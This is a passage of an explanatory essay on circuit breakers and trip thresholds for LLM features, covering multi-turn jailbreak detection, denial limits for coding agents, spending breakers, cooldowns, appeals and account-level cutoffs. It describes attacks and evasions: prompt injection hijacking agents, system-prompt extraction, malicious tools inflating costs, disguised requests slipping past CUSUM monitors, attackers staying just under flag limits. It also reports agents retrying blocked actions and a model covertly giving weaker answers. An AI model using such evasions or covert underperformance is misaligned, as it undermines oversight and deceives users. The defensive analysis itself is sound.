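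Yan and colleagues tested their system on three collections of attacks in which the user leads a model towards harmful content step by step. On average, it raised the alarm 1.1 to 1.2 turns before the model produced harmful content, while five guardrails that judged each turn separately did so too late. The early warnings came mainly from another component, which simulates how the conversation might continue, while the CUSUM mainly suppressed false alarms. Even so, the system raised false alarms on 6.6% to 8% of harmless conversations. That would be far too many for a breaker, although the researchers deliberately chose harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks.

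*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that there is a lower bound on any detector's delay, and that CUSUM (Page's method) approaches this bound as the vendor makes false alarms rarer. But this assumes that an attack makes the scores rise. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 conversations with attackers who disguised the meaning of their requests. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations, but the monitor raised only 829 alarms, so it missed at least two-thirds of the successful attacks. The scores in attack conversations had no upward drift for CUSUM to add up.

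### Trip rules in published products

Two AI companies have published trip rules for coding agents, programs in which a language model runs commands on a user's computer. In both products, a second model reviews risky commands and can deny them. The breaker counts each denial as a flag against the agent instead of a human user. The agent may be overeager, or an attacker may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page.

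According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its Codex agent stops after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. Both counts apply to a single turn, which is the agent's work on one instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives limits of three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode has since become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

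Codex's count of denials in a row has the same weakness as Fowler's counter, because any result other than a denial resets it. The second limit makes up for this. If an agent repeatedly got two denials and then an approval, that limit would stop it at the fourteenth review in Codex and the twenty-ninth in Claude Code. Codex's second limit allows up to nine denials in every fifty reviews for as long as the turn lasts, while Claude Code's ends the session at the twentieth denial, however far apart the denials are.

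A denial count that never goes down is practical only if wrong denials are rare. Anthropic's reviewer uses a fast filter, then checks the actions it blocks more carefully. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, a rate that would produce twenty wrong denials in about 235 reviewed actions. The second stage lowered the rate to 0.4%, or twenty wrong denials in about 5,000 actions. Anthropic notes that even 0.4% would be a serious problem if each wrong denial ended the session. Because the breaker trips only after several denials, a wrong one usually leads to a single retry, with the agent looking for another way to do the job.

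OpenAI's denial rate is of a similar order. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the company's internal use, in which the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions. If denials at that rate were independent, three in a row would happen about once in a million reviews. In practice, most runs of three probably come from an agent that keeps trying variations of the same blocked action, which is the behaviour the rule is meant to catch.

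Neither company has shown that its thresholds work better than, say, four in a row or fifteen in total. The thresholds also suit a setting where a trip does little harm, because a person is usually there to take over.

Some published limits that resemble trip thresholds are ordinary rate limits. *MCP Guardian* (Kumar, Girdhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five requests a minute for each access token (here a credential).

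### A breaker that counts dollars

A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for useless computation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a paper from September, study a version aimed at agents that call outside tools. A malicious tool returns a long but plausible result and suggests another call. The agent keeps the result in its conversation, and the model's provider bills the whole conversation again at every later call. If the first prompt has P tokens and each result adds T more, N calls process

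N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens. With assumed values of 1,000 for P and 800 for T, thirty calls process 378,000 tokens. In the researchers' tests, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and 51 of 69 attack sessions cost more than $0.10. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025.

Their spending breaker adds up the listed price of every call in a session and stops further calls once the total exceeds a limit. The preset limits are $0.05 (strict), $0.10 (moderate) and $0.50 (relaxed). The other three safeguards limit the size of the prompt, its growth from one call to the next and the number of tool calls.

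The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under each of the three presets, and the four safeguards together stopped all 123 replays. This is only weak evidence for the spending breaker, because the growth limit fired first in 40 of the 41 attacks and the prompt limit in the other. The growth limit also caused only 2 false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. The spending breaker is needed for attacks that avoid sudden growth, such as one that makes the model write long and expensive answers. In a constructed attack like this, it fired after total spending reached $0.105. It overshot its limit because the cost of a call is known only after the call, so the breaker can stop the next call but can't recover the money for the last one.

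Long legitimate workflows caused more trouble. A fixed limit of $0.10 stopped nine of 24 before they had finished, and only 13 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues then tried a budget that starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent completes milestones, which the surrounding software verifies without relying on the model's own report. This budget stopped none of the workflows, and 22 succeeded, at an average cost of $0.113, compared with $0.099 under the fixed limit. The comparison covers one model from one provider. The order of the runs also seemed to matter under the fixed limit. Only 4 of 12 workflows succeeded when they ran first, compared with 9 of 12 when they ran second, possibly because the provider charges less for text it has recently processed.

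A spending limit differs from a flag limit mainly in that the money spent is itself the harm, while a flag is only evidence of harm. In the tests, one type of attack estimated the spending limit and adjusted its size to stay below it. Nine of its 14 sessions avoided the breaker this way, but none of those nine cost the victim more than $0.10. Under a flag limit, however, an attacker who stops at four flags may already have the complete system prompt.

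A spending limit needs no classifier, so clever wording can't hide a request from it, and the spending total rises even during distillation. But every honest request also raises the total, whereas most innocent users trigger no flags on a typical day. The limit therefore has to allow for the largest legitimate job, and the total alone doesn't show whether the vendor is dealing with distillation or a large honest customer.

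## What happens after a trip, and how access is restored

When the support assistant's breaker trips, the user loses access to the chat for thirty minutes. The vendor could have chosen a milder or harsher response, or a series of responses that get harsher as flags accumulate.

### From a short delay to a suspended account

The mildest response is to delay answers, for example by 30 seconds each after the fifth flag. A shopper flagged by mistake would find this annoying but could still learn where the parcel is. An automated attack that needs 200,000 queries, which is in the range Davies and colleagues reported for their automated search, would take 69 days on one account if the vendor also blocks simultaneous requests. But the delay would add only five minutes for someone who needs ten more attempts to extract a short system prompt.

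The next step is extra checking. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic reserves the right to temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the stricter setting catches 97% of attempts instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then succeeds 1.5 times on average instead of five. An innocent user who makes 200 requests a day has an average of two blocked every day, instead of one every five days. Those extra flags also count toward the breaker's limit. If the limit is five flags a day, this user would reach it about one day in 19, so a single false trip could easily lead to more. The vendor can prevent this by counting only flags that the normal setting would also have raised.

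For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, and depending on the account's recent activity, OpenAI may show users a message that additional safety checks can take extra time. Users can retry with a faster model, which may be less capable.

In a weaker mode, the feature keeps answering but without whatever the attacker is after. The bicycle shop's assistant could stop searching its document store, so it could still explain how to measure an inner tube but couldn't retrieve a supplier contract. The vendor could also remove the assistant's tools, such as the one that looks up orders, though many innocent shoppers came to use it. Neither change protects the system prompt, which the model still receives with every conversation. To protect it, the vendor would have to run the weaker mode on a shorter prompt without the refund rule.

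A weaker mode can also mean a less capable model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can have another Claude model answer a request that a safety classifier has declined. The conversation then stays with that model for about an hour, mainly to avoid paying for attempts that the first model would decline again. A single refusal triggers the switch, and an attacker can probably get the stronger model back by starting a new conversation. An attacker who wants help with hacking gets it from a less capable model, but the switch doesn't protect a system prompt, because the fallback model receives the prompt too.

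The harm to innocent users depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after Anthropic released it in June 2026, and being moved to a weaker model. The question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

When a request asks a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic recommends no fallback, so the refusal stands. Anthropic also charges for these refusals, and for refusals of requests about biology or developing competing models, even if the model has produced no output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around the safeguards at scale. A customer pays very little for one wrongly refused question, while an attacker pays for every failed attempt. Anthropic limits the charge to categories where it measures few false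 positives.

Switching the feature off stops both the attacker and innocent users from getting anything through that account. Microsoft suggests having an open breaker return default or stored answers. For the bicycle shop, that could be a page of delivery times and return rules, which would satisfy many shoppers and contains nothing secret. Microsoft also describes recording requests while the breaker is open and replaying them once the service is back. This would be a mistake on an LLM feature because the software would carry out the attacker's recorded requests after the cooldown.

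A suspension covers the whole account, including any other products that use the same login. A customer of five years can therefore lose a lot, while an attacker who can open a new account for free loses almost nothing.

### Why the half-open trial fails

In the original pattern, a few successful calls after the cooldown are good evidence that someone has repaired the service. Microsoft's version of the pattern also lets the breaker ping the service periodically until it responds, instead of waiting for a timer. But a cooldown doesn't stop an attacker from trying again, and the breaker has no comparable way to check a person's intentions.

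An ordinary user who has 0.1% of requests wrongly flagged passes the support assistant's three-request trial 99.7% of the time, and so does an attacker who asks three harmless questions about tyres. The toxicologist from the earlier example, who has 5% wrongly flagged, passes only 86% of the time. Making the trial stricter mostly keeps out innocent specialists. If the vendor extends it to 20 requests, the attacker still passes 98% of the time, but the toxicologist passes only 36% of the time.

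Microsoft's pattern also uses the trial to protect a recovering service from a flood of requests. That reason doesn't apply either, because the model was never overloaded. The trial's one use on an LLM feature is to test a repair to the guardrail. If a faulty update makes the guardrail flag harmless questions and trips the breaker for everybody, a few harmless questions will show whether the repair worked.

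Restoring an individual user's access has to depend on something an attacker can't produce at will, possibly waiting time. Anthropic removes its stricter filters "after a period of no or few violations". An attacker can also behave well for that long, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good intent, but a week-long period would still delay the attacker by a week.

Another option is to find out who the user is. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it rerouted requests from some accounts that its monitors had flagged for suspicious cyber activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, those accounts could regain access to the model by joining a programme that OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* calls a "trust-based approach". OpenAI acknowledged that joining would not suit everyone, and planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. Request-level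 checks spare innocent users the vetting, but they don't take a user's earlier requests into account.

The vendor can also restore access on probation, for instance with a limit of two flags instead of five for the next week. That gives a returning attacker fewer attempts before the next trip, but it would also cut off the toxicologist sooner.

### How many attempts one account gets

Suppose the breaker trips at five flags in an hour and has a one-hour cooldown. Suppose also that the guardrail stops 199 attempts in 200, and that the attacker uses one account and always passes the half-open trial. (All the numbers in this example are assumed.)

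| Vendor's rule | Attacker's approach | Flagged attempts, first day | Flagged attempts, first week | Chance of at least one success in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour cooldown | Trips every time | 120 | 840 | 99% |
| One-hour cooldown | Stops at four an hour | 96 | 672 | 97% |
| Cooldown doubles after each trip | Trips every time | 25 | 40 | 18% |
| Cooldown doubles after each trip | Stops at four an hour | 96 | 672 | 97% |
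| Second limit of 20 flags in seven days | Stays below both limits | 19 | 19 | 9% |

With the fixed cooldown, an attacker gets more attempts by tripping the breaker than by staying below the limit. A program can make five attempts in seconds, wait an hour and repeat, for a total of 120 a day. Staying below the limit allows four an hour, or 96 a day. Tripping the breaker yields fewer attempts only if the cooldown is longer than 75 minutes, because five attempts every 75 minutes is the same rate as four an hour.

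Doubling the cooldown after each trip gives waits of one, two, four, eight and sixteen hours. The attacker trips the breaker at hours 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, and so gets 25 flagged attempts on the first day. Microsoft recommends a similarly increasing time-out for faults that persist. However, an attacker who stops at four flags an hour never trips the breaker and so never faces a cooldown. Old trips also need to expire, or an innocent user who trips the breaker twice a year would be locked out for sixteen hours at the fifth trip.

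A second counter that trips at 20 flags in any seven days closes most of this gap. An attacker who stays below both limits then gets 19 flagged attempts a week instead of 672. This works only if flags stay in the weekly count until they are seven days old. In Microsoft's pattern, the failure count resets when the breaker closes again. If the weekly count did the same, an attacker who tripped the hourly limit at every fifth flag would never reach 20.

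Ordinary users, who get 0.2 wrong flags a day, would falsely trip even a weekly limit of ten only about twice per million user-weeks. The actual limit is higher, which helps people who rephrase a wrongly blocked question, since three bouts of five flags still fit under it. The toxicologist, who gets ten wrong flags a day, would reach it in about two days.

The weekly limit mainly slows attackers down. An attacker who continues at 19 flagged attempts a week has a 61% chance of at least one success after ten weeks, unless someone looks at the account in the meantime. The limit also doesn't count attempts that the guardrail misses. If the guardrail catches 35% of attempts, as PromptGuard 2 did against LeakAgent, an attacker with 19 flags a week can get about 35 other attempts through to the model. Each new account also starts with zero flags.

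### Two designs from Microsoft

Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which hospitals and other health organisations use to build chat assistants, has a safeguard similar to the support assistant's breaker. According to Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring*, the service blocks and logs each problematic prompt, and after several in a short period it blocks the end user from the assistant's generative answers. If the user hasn't signed in, the service can only block the conversation, so the person can presumably start another.

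Microsoft doesn't specify how many prompts trigger a block or how short the period is, and it describes no cooldown or trial. Instead, the customer's staff can see the problematic prompts and the blocked users on one page and can unblock anyone. This avoids the problem with the half-open trial, because a person who reads five prompts can often tell a patient from an attacker. But a patient blocked by mistake on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday to regain access.

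The choice of signals makes such mistakes more likely. Microsoft requires filters for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and jailbreaks on new connections to Azure OpenAI, and uses them for the abuse monitoring. A patient who writes several messages about hurting themselves could therefore lose access, just as someone trying to break the assistant's rules would. A health service would want to handle self-harm flags separately and give the patient a way to reach a person.

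The other design covers Azure OpenAI itself, the service through which companies use OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft classifies harmful content in prompts and answers, then scores each customer's pattern of use by how frequent and severe that content is and whether it looks intentional. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as one example of intent.

Microsoft reviews flagged material before deciding what to do. By default, another model may check a sample of the material, and authorised employees may review it when the automated review is too uncertain or unavailable. If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or terminate access if the customer doesn't act, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

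A customer who gets such an email may have thousands of end users and not know which of them caused it. Microsoft offers a separate feature that ranks end users by an abuse score, but it works only if the customer sends a user identifier with each request.

The healthcare service blocks first and has people review the case afterwards, while Azure OpenAI reviews before it suspends. This difference makes sense because a false trip in the healthcare service affects one user's generative answers, while a wrong suspension on Azure could stop a company's whole product. But a review that takes two days would come too late to protect a short system prompt from extraction, though it could still stop most of a distillation campaign that runs for weeks.

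### What the message should say

An attacker sees the same message as an innocent user. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that can read files and send emails. Hidden instructions make it try to open a protected password file, and a security layer blocks the attempt. If the reason given is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists and email that fact to the attacker. By repeating this with other files, the attacker can learn which ones the system protects.

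The bicycle shop has the same problem if its assistant answers a question about one supplier with "I can't share that contract" and a question about another with "I found nothing". A competitor with a list of 50 suppliers could work out which ones the shop uses without reading any documents. The vendor can prevent this by giving the same answer in both cases.

Chinaei proposes recording each refusal and treating the agent's next action as possibly influenced by it. The prototype blocked all three attacks in its evaluation, but that is a very small test. The rule may also stop harmless actions that follow a refusal.

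A vague refusal doesn't protect information that the permitted answers leak. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Diffix, a system that answers statistical questions about a database of people. Diffix adds random noise to its answers and suppresses those about very small groups. The researchers assumed that a suppressed question returns zero, which reveals less than an error message because the noise can also produce a zero. Their optimised attack still inferred a private attribute with 91.7% accuracy for the 55.4% of people it targeted, using at most 32 questions per person.

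A vendor could borrow one idea from Diffix. Its limit for suppression varies randomly around four people but stays the same for the same group, so nobody can find the average by repeating the question. A breaker could similarly pick a random limit between three and seven flags an hour for each account and keep it. An attacker who wanted to be certain of not tripping it would have to stop at two flags an hour, or 48 a day instead of 96, but accounts with low limits would have more false trips.

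Anthropic tried hiding one of its safeguards from users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how, at launch, Claude Fable 5 openly moved requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to a weaker model. But Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would deliberately give less effective answers to requests for help developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and the company reversed the policy the day after the launch.

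In an explanation that Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, Anthropic says that "visible safeguards can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It says hidden safeguards can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. The company nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

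Hiding a trip from the user also makes mistaken trips hard to find. A researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame the model, or their own question, and has no reason to appeal. The vendor then hears no complaints and may conclude that the filter works well.

Precise messages can save honest developers a lot of work. Anthropic now names the policy area behind most refusals. One label, "reasoning_extraction", often results from a developer's own template, such as one with a field called "reasoning" for the model to fill in. A developer who sees that label can find the field and reword it. By contrast, an Azure customer who got an error about "unusual behavior" in May 2026 learned from Microsoft staff on a public forum that abuse detection had temporarily blocked the service. However, attackers can also use a label to learn which classifier to target.

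Hiding the length of the cooldown mostly inconveniences innocent users, because an attacker can measure it by trying again every few minutes. The exact wording that triggered the guardrail, the guardrail's confidence score and the number of flags left before a trip are more useful to an attacker, who could use them to adjust the next attempt. The support assistant's message could therefore be: "We have paused this chat until 14:37 because several messages appeared to ask for restricted information. If this is a mistake, email the shop and quote reference 4471." Staff can use the reference to look up the details that the message leaves out.

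### Appeals and logs

Appeals matter mainly for longer blocks, since a thirty-minute cooldown usually ends before anyone reads the appeal. OpenAI issues warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and puts an appeal link in its notification emails. People who can't get into their email can use a form to contest a warning or a closure. OpenAI asks them to describe their activity and explain why they think the decision was wrong, but doesn't promise to restore access.

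Automatic restoration after short blocks keeps the number of appeals manageable. In the earlier example, users who rephrased wrongly blocked questions caused about 200 extra false trips per million user-days, or 20 a day on a service with 100,000 daily users. If each trip led to an appeal that took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take more than three hours a day.

Attackers can appeal too, but a user who claims to have been testing security is sometimes telling the truth. To judge that claim, a reviewer needs the flagged messages, their times and the guardrail's results. The program can count triggers from the times alone, so appeals are the main reason to store what people wrote. Storing it creates a privacy problem, especially in health care. According to Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards*, customers of the healthcare agent service can have conversation logs deleted automatically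 after 1 to 180 days. If a vendor keeps the text for only one day, a reviewer who considers an appeal on the third day will have little evidence. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft lets some customers with highly sensitive data opt out of human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

Logging errors can make the breaker count too few refusals or too many. A refusal from one of Anthropic's classifiers arrives as a normal, successful response, so a standard circuit breaker library that counts server errors would record no flags. Anthropic advises developers to log refusals as a separate signal. A single turn can also produce several refusals if an agent has passed parts of the job to other agents. A breaker set to trip at five flags could then trip on one harmless question, unless the vendor counts at most one flag per user message.

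## Whom to cut off: one user, one tenant or everyone

The breaker in the bicycle shop's chat could cut off one user only because the system could link five flagged messages to the same person. A vendor that can't tell its users apart can only end the conversation or cut off everyone at the shop. If it ends the conversation, an attacker can start a new one in seconds.

Suppose the vendor has 500 tenants, all as large as the bicycle shop, so 2 million shoppers a month use the assistant.

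| Scope | How the breaker knows whom to cut off | Who loses out in a false trip | How an attacker continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Conversation number | One shopper, for one conversation | Opens a new chat |
| User | Login | One shopper, in every conversation | Registers another account |
| Tenant | The shop's contract and access key | All 4,000 of the shop's shoppers | Goes to another shop with the same assistant |
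| Feature | No identity needed | Everyone who uses that function, in all 500 shops | Looks for another route to the same function |
| Whole service | No identity needed | All 2 million shoppers | Waits, or turns to another vendor |

A breaker that ends only the current session is easy to build and works for shops whose customers never log in. It interrupts attacks that lead the model towards an answer over many turns, because a new chat starts without the earlier conversation, but it hardly slows down someone who tries one unrelated wording after another.

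How well a per-user breaker works depends on how hard it is to get another account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers generally make users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Few people would show an ID card to ask about a parcel, so a shop's chat will usually have to accept weaker proof of identity. If each shop has its own login, one person could also collect four flags at each of the 500 shops, 2,000 in all, without tripping any breaker.

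The vendor knows its tenants much better than it knows their shoppers, because tenants sign contracts and pay bills. But cutting off the bicycle shop over one shopper's messages blocks thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and the attacker can carry on at another shop. Cutting off a tenant makes more sense when the tenant is the attacker, such as a company that signed up to collect answers for distillation.

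### OpenAI's checks on organisations and their users

The vendor probably doesn't run its own model. If it buys access from OpenAI, OpenAI treats all 500 shops as one customer organisation.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced checks that work much like a circuit breaker for each organisation. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If these requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5.

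A developer can send OpenAI a `safety_identifier` with each request, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then act against that user instead of the developer's whole organisation. OpenAI suggests creating the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, so that it doesn't reveal who the person is.

The mildest action is a delay. Chat services usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. For a user who may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold the stream back while it runs more checks. The answer starts to appear if it passes, but if it fails, the request stops before the user sees any of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* points out that a notice of an extra check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, so a vendor shouldn't count these delays as flags.

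When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers over risky or suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

That makes a wrong block hard to correct. Since the vendor creates the identifiers, it could presumably give an innocent customer a new one. But OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a new identifier doesn't show OpenAI whether the user is a wrongly blocked customer or a returning attacker.

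The vendor also decides how many shoppers a block affects. A block affects only one shopper if each has their own identifier, but it would permanently cut off all 4,000 of a shop's shoppers if they share one. If the vendor sends no identifiers, a shopper who keeps asking about nerve agents could eventually cause all 500 shops to lose access to the model.

OpenAI accepts a session ID as the identifier for people who haven't logged in. Blocking a session ID, even permanently, stops an attacker only until their next chat. Their violations may continue to count against the vendor, since OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

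Poorly designed identifiers can also extend a block to other users. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards requests and user identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. For one common type of request, the gateway shortens identifiers to 64 characters. If the vendor built its identifiers from a long shop name followed by a customer number, this could cut off part or all of the number and leave two shoppers with the same identifier, so a block on either would affect both.

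Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds may lose access to the models that OpenAI considers most capable in cybersecurity. If the organisation sends user identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the affected user, after human review and warnings. The restriction lasts seven days, but a customer who wants access back sooner can contact support. In the checks for GPT-5, by contrast, seven days is usually the time an organisation has to stop the requests.

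### What Anthropic and Microsoft leave to the customer

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends many of the same precautions to companies that build on Claude. They should store an ID with each request, consider requiring an account, and warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. For a more thorough system, Anthropic suggests that staff review flagged prompts and restrict users with high violation rates. Customers can choose whether to pass hashed user IDs to Anthropic.

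If a customer passes on user identifiers, Anthropic says it can "more precisely pinpoint violations". It doesn't promise to act only against the user concerned, and it warns customers that breaking its terms may lead to suspension. Vercel, which lists Anthropic among the providers that receive the identifiers, goes further and says they direct a provider's action at one user instead of the whole team's traffic.

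Microsoft offers Azure OpenAI customers a report on potentially abusive users, which Qiyang (2024) announced as part of a public preview in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*. The report gives each of these users an abuse score between 0 and 1 and shows how the score has changed, how many of the user's requests were abusive, and in which categories.

The customer has to set up a content filter and a database as well as send user IDs. Microsoft advises customers to combine the report with other information and check whether the listed users are abusive before slowing them down or suspending them. A person therefore makes the decision, unlike in Microsoft's healthcare agent service. The report's companion charts of blocked content cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so a vendor shouldn't rely on this tool to find someone trying to extract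 its system prompt.

### Why the vendor also needs its own breaker

The provider can cut off the vendor, and the vendor can cut off its tenants and their shoppers. A vendor therefore runs its own breaker partly to protect its secrets and partly to keep the provider from cutting it off.

These purposes call for different guardrails. If a shopper asks the bicycle shop's assistant how to make a nerve agent, the provider may count the request against the vendor, even though the model will almost certainly refuse and the request doesn't threaten the refund rule. The provider has little reason to care who reads the refund rule. The vendor therefore needs guardrails for both, and can get some help with the provider's rules. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool, and Anthropic offers free extra filters to customers who ask for them.

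The vendor can also count the provider's errors. OpenAI returns the error code `cyber_policy` when a request exceeds its cybersecurity limits. If the vendor records which shopper caused the error, it can add a flag to that shopper's count. But an organisation-wide restriction returns the same code for everyone, so the vendor should stop counting these errors once unrelated shoppers start getting them.

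It helps to act before the provider does, because the vendor can then suspend a shopper for a day, read the messages and restore access if it made a mistake. It can't do this once OpenAI has blocked the shopper's identifier. But a vendor that worries about losing access to its model may set its limits too low. A shop selling laboratory supplies would then lose chemists as customers.

Several companies have lost access for their whole staff at once. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentinian financial technology firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), employees relied on the accounts for daily work, and the company could appeal only through a web form. The accounts were restored after about 15 hours, and the suspension was attributed to a false positive.

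NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic did not specify which terms Belo had supposedly broken, so it is unclear whether one employee's messages were the cause. Tom's Hardware thought an automated system was likely responsible. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) also attributes the suspension to automated safeguards, but an AI wrote that summary, so it is weak confirmation.

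*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post by an anonymous user called alpinisme, gives a similar account of an agricultural technology company where about 70 people lost their Claude accounts on the same morning. Nobody has verified the story. The poster blames one person's behaviour, but Anthropic had given the company no reason. According to the post, the company's API keys, which let its software call Claude directly, continued to work. If an attacker had been using one of those keys, the suspension would have locked out about 70 employees without stopping the attacker.

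A thief with the vendor's API key can send requests straight to the provider, bypassing the vendor's breaker, and can leave out the identifier or make one up. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a company that lost its account suspects that somebody else had misused one of its keys, though this too is one side's unverified claim. The vendor's only quick remedy for a leaked key is to revoke it, which OpenAI recommends doing promptly.

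None of these cases confirms that an entire organisation lost access because of one user's behaviour. OpenAI's documentation is better evidence that this can happen, since it lists the risk as a reason to send identifiers.

### When everyone has to lose the feature

Cutting off 2 million shoppers because of one attacker makes sense only if the attacker could otherwise succeed through any of the 500 shops. That could happen if the tenants share the secret, for instance because the vendor inserts the same instructions into every shop's system prompt or keeps all the repair manuals in one document store. It could also happen if the attacker has found a wording that gets past the guardrail in every shop, such as a universal jailbreak.

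Like smaller trips, a global trip protects a document store better than it protects a short secret, which has probably leaked by the time the vendor notices. The strongest reason for a global trip is a prompt that works against every shop, because people can share it, and more of them can use it the longer the feature stays on. The vendor can avoid the need for some global trips by giving each shop its own instructions and document store, so that cutting off one shop is enough.

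A thirty-minute cooldown would be useless after a global trip, because the wording would still work afterwards. The feature has to stay off until the vendor's staff have blocked the wording or replaced the secret.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic says it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

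By these criteria, flags seem a poor reason to switch the feature off for everyone. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher for ease of use than one that needs many retries, so the attack that most deserves a global response sets off the fewest guardrails. A vendor would do better to act on evidence that an attack succeeded, such as a researcher's report, its own system prompt posted online, or a later review that finds forbidden answers.

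### Bing Chat, Grok and Claude Fable 5

In February 2023, Microsoft limited everyone using its new Bing chatbot to five turns (a question and an answer) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could confuse the model, and didn't mention attacks or guardrails. Five days later it was raising the limits to six and 60, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

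People at Microsoft made that decision, and they set a fixed quota instead of a breaker. It still shows that a limit can apply widely and barely affect most users. Microsoft found that the vast majority of users got their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit would also have interrupted any attack that needed a long conversation, but an attacker who needed only short ones could clear the chat with one click and have ten sessions a day.

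Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a clearer case of restricting a feature because of abuse, though the abuse wasn't extraction. In January 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, cites a researcher who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images per hour over 24 hours. On 9 January, after widespread condemnation, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. The reports don't suggest that a counter triggered the decision.

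The restriction relied on payment details to identify users. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this was unconvincing because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women in the altered pictures, said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. If she is right, the restriction left many of the abusers with access and cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

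The restriction also left other routes open. It covered requests made to Grok's account on the social network X, but any user could still reach Grok through an "edit image" button, Gold reports in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*. The separate Grok app still generated images without a subscription, according to Arab News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026). A vendor would make the same mistake if it switched off document search in its chat window but forgot the mobile app.

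On 14 January, X announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It applied to all users, including those who paid (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Restricting the type of request rather than the users suited the problem better because the abusers had no identity in common.

A provider that can't identify the users it must block may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. That month, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for everyone, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude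 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also records. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

After the government issued its order, Anthropic decided how widely the cut-off had to apply. It could tell its customers apart, but it didn't know the one fact about them that the order depended on.

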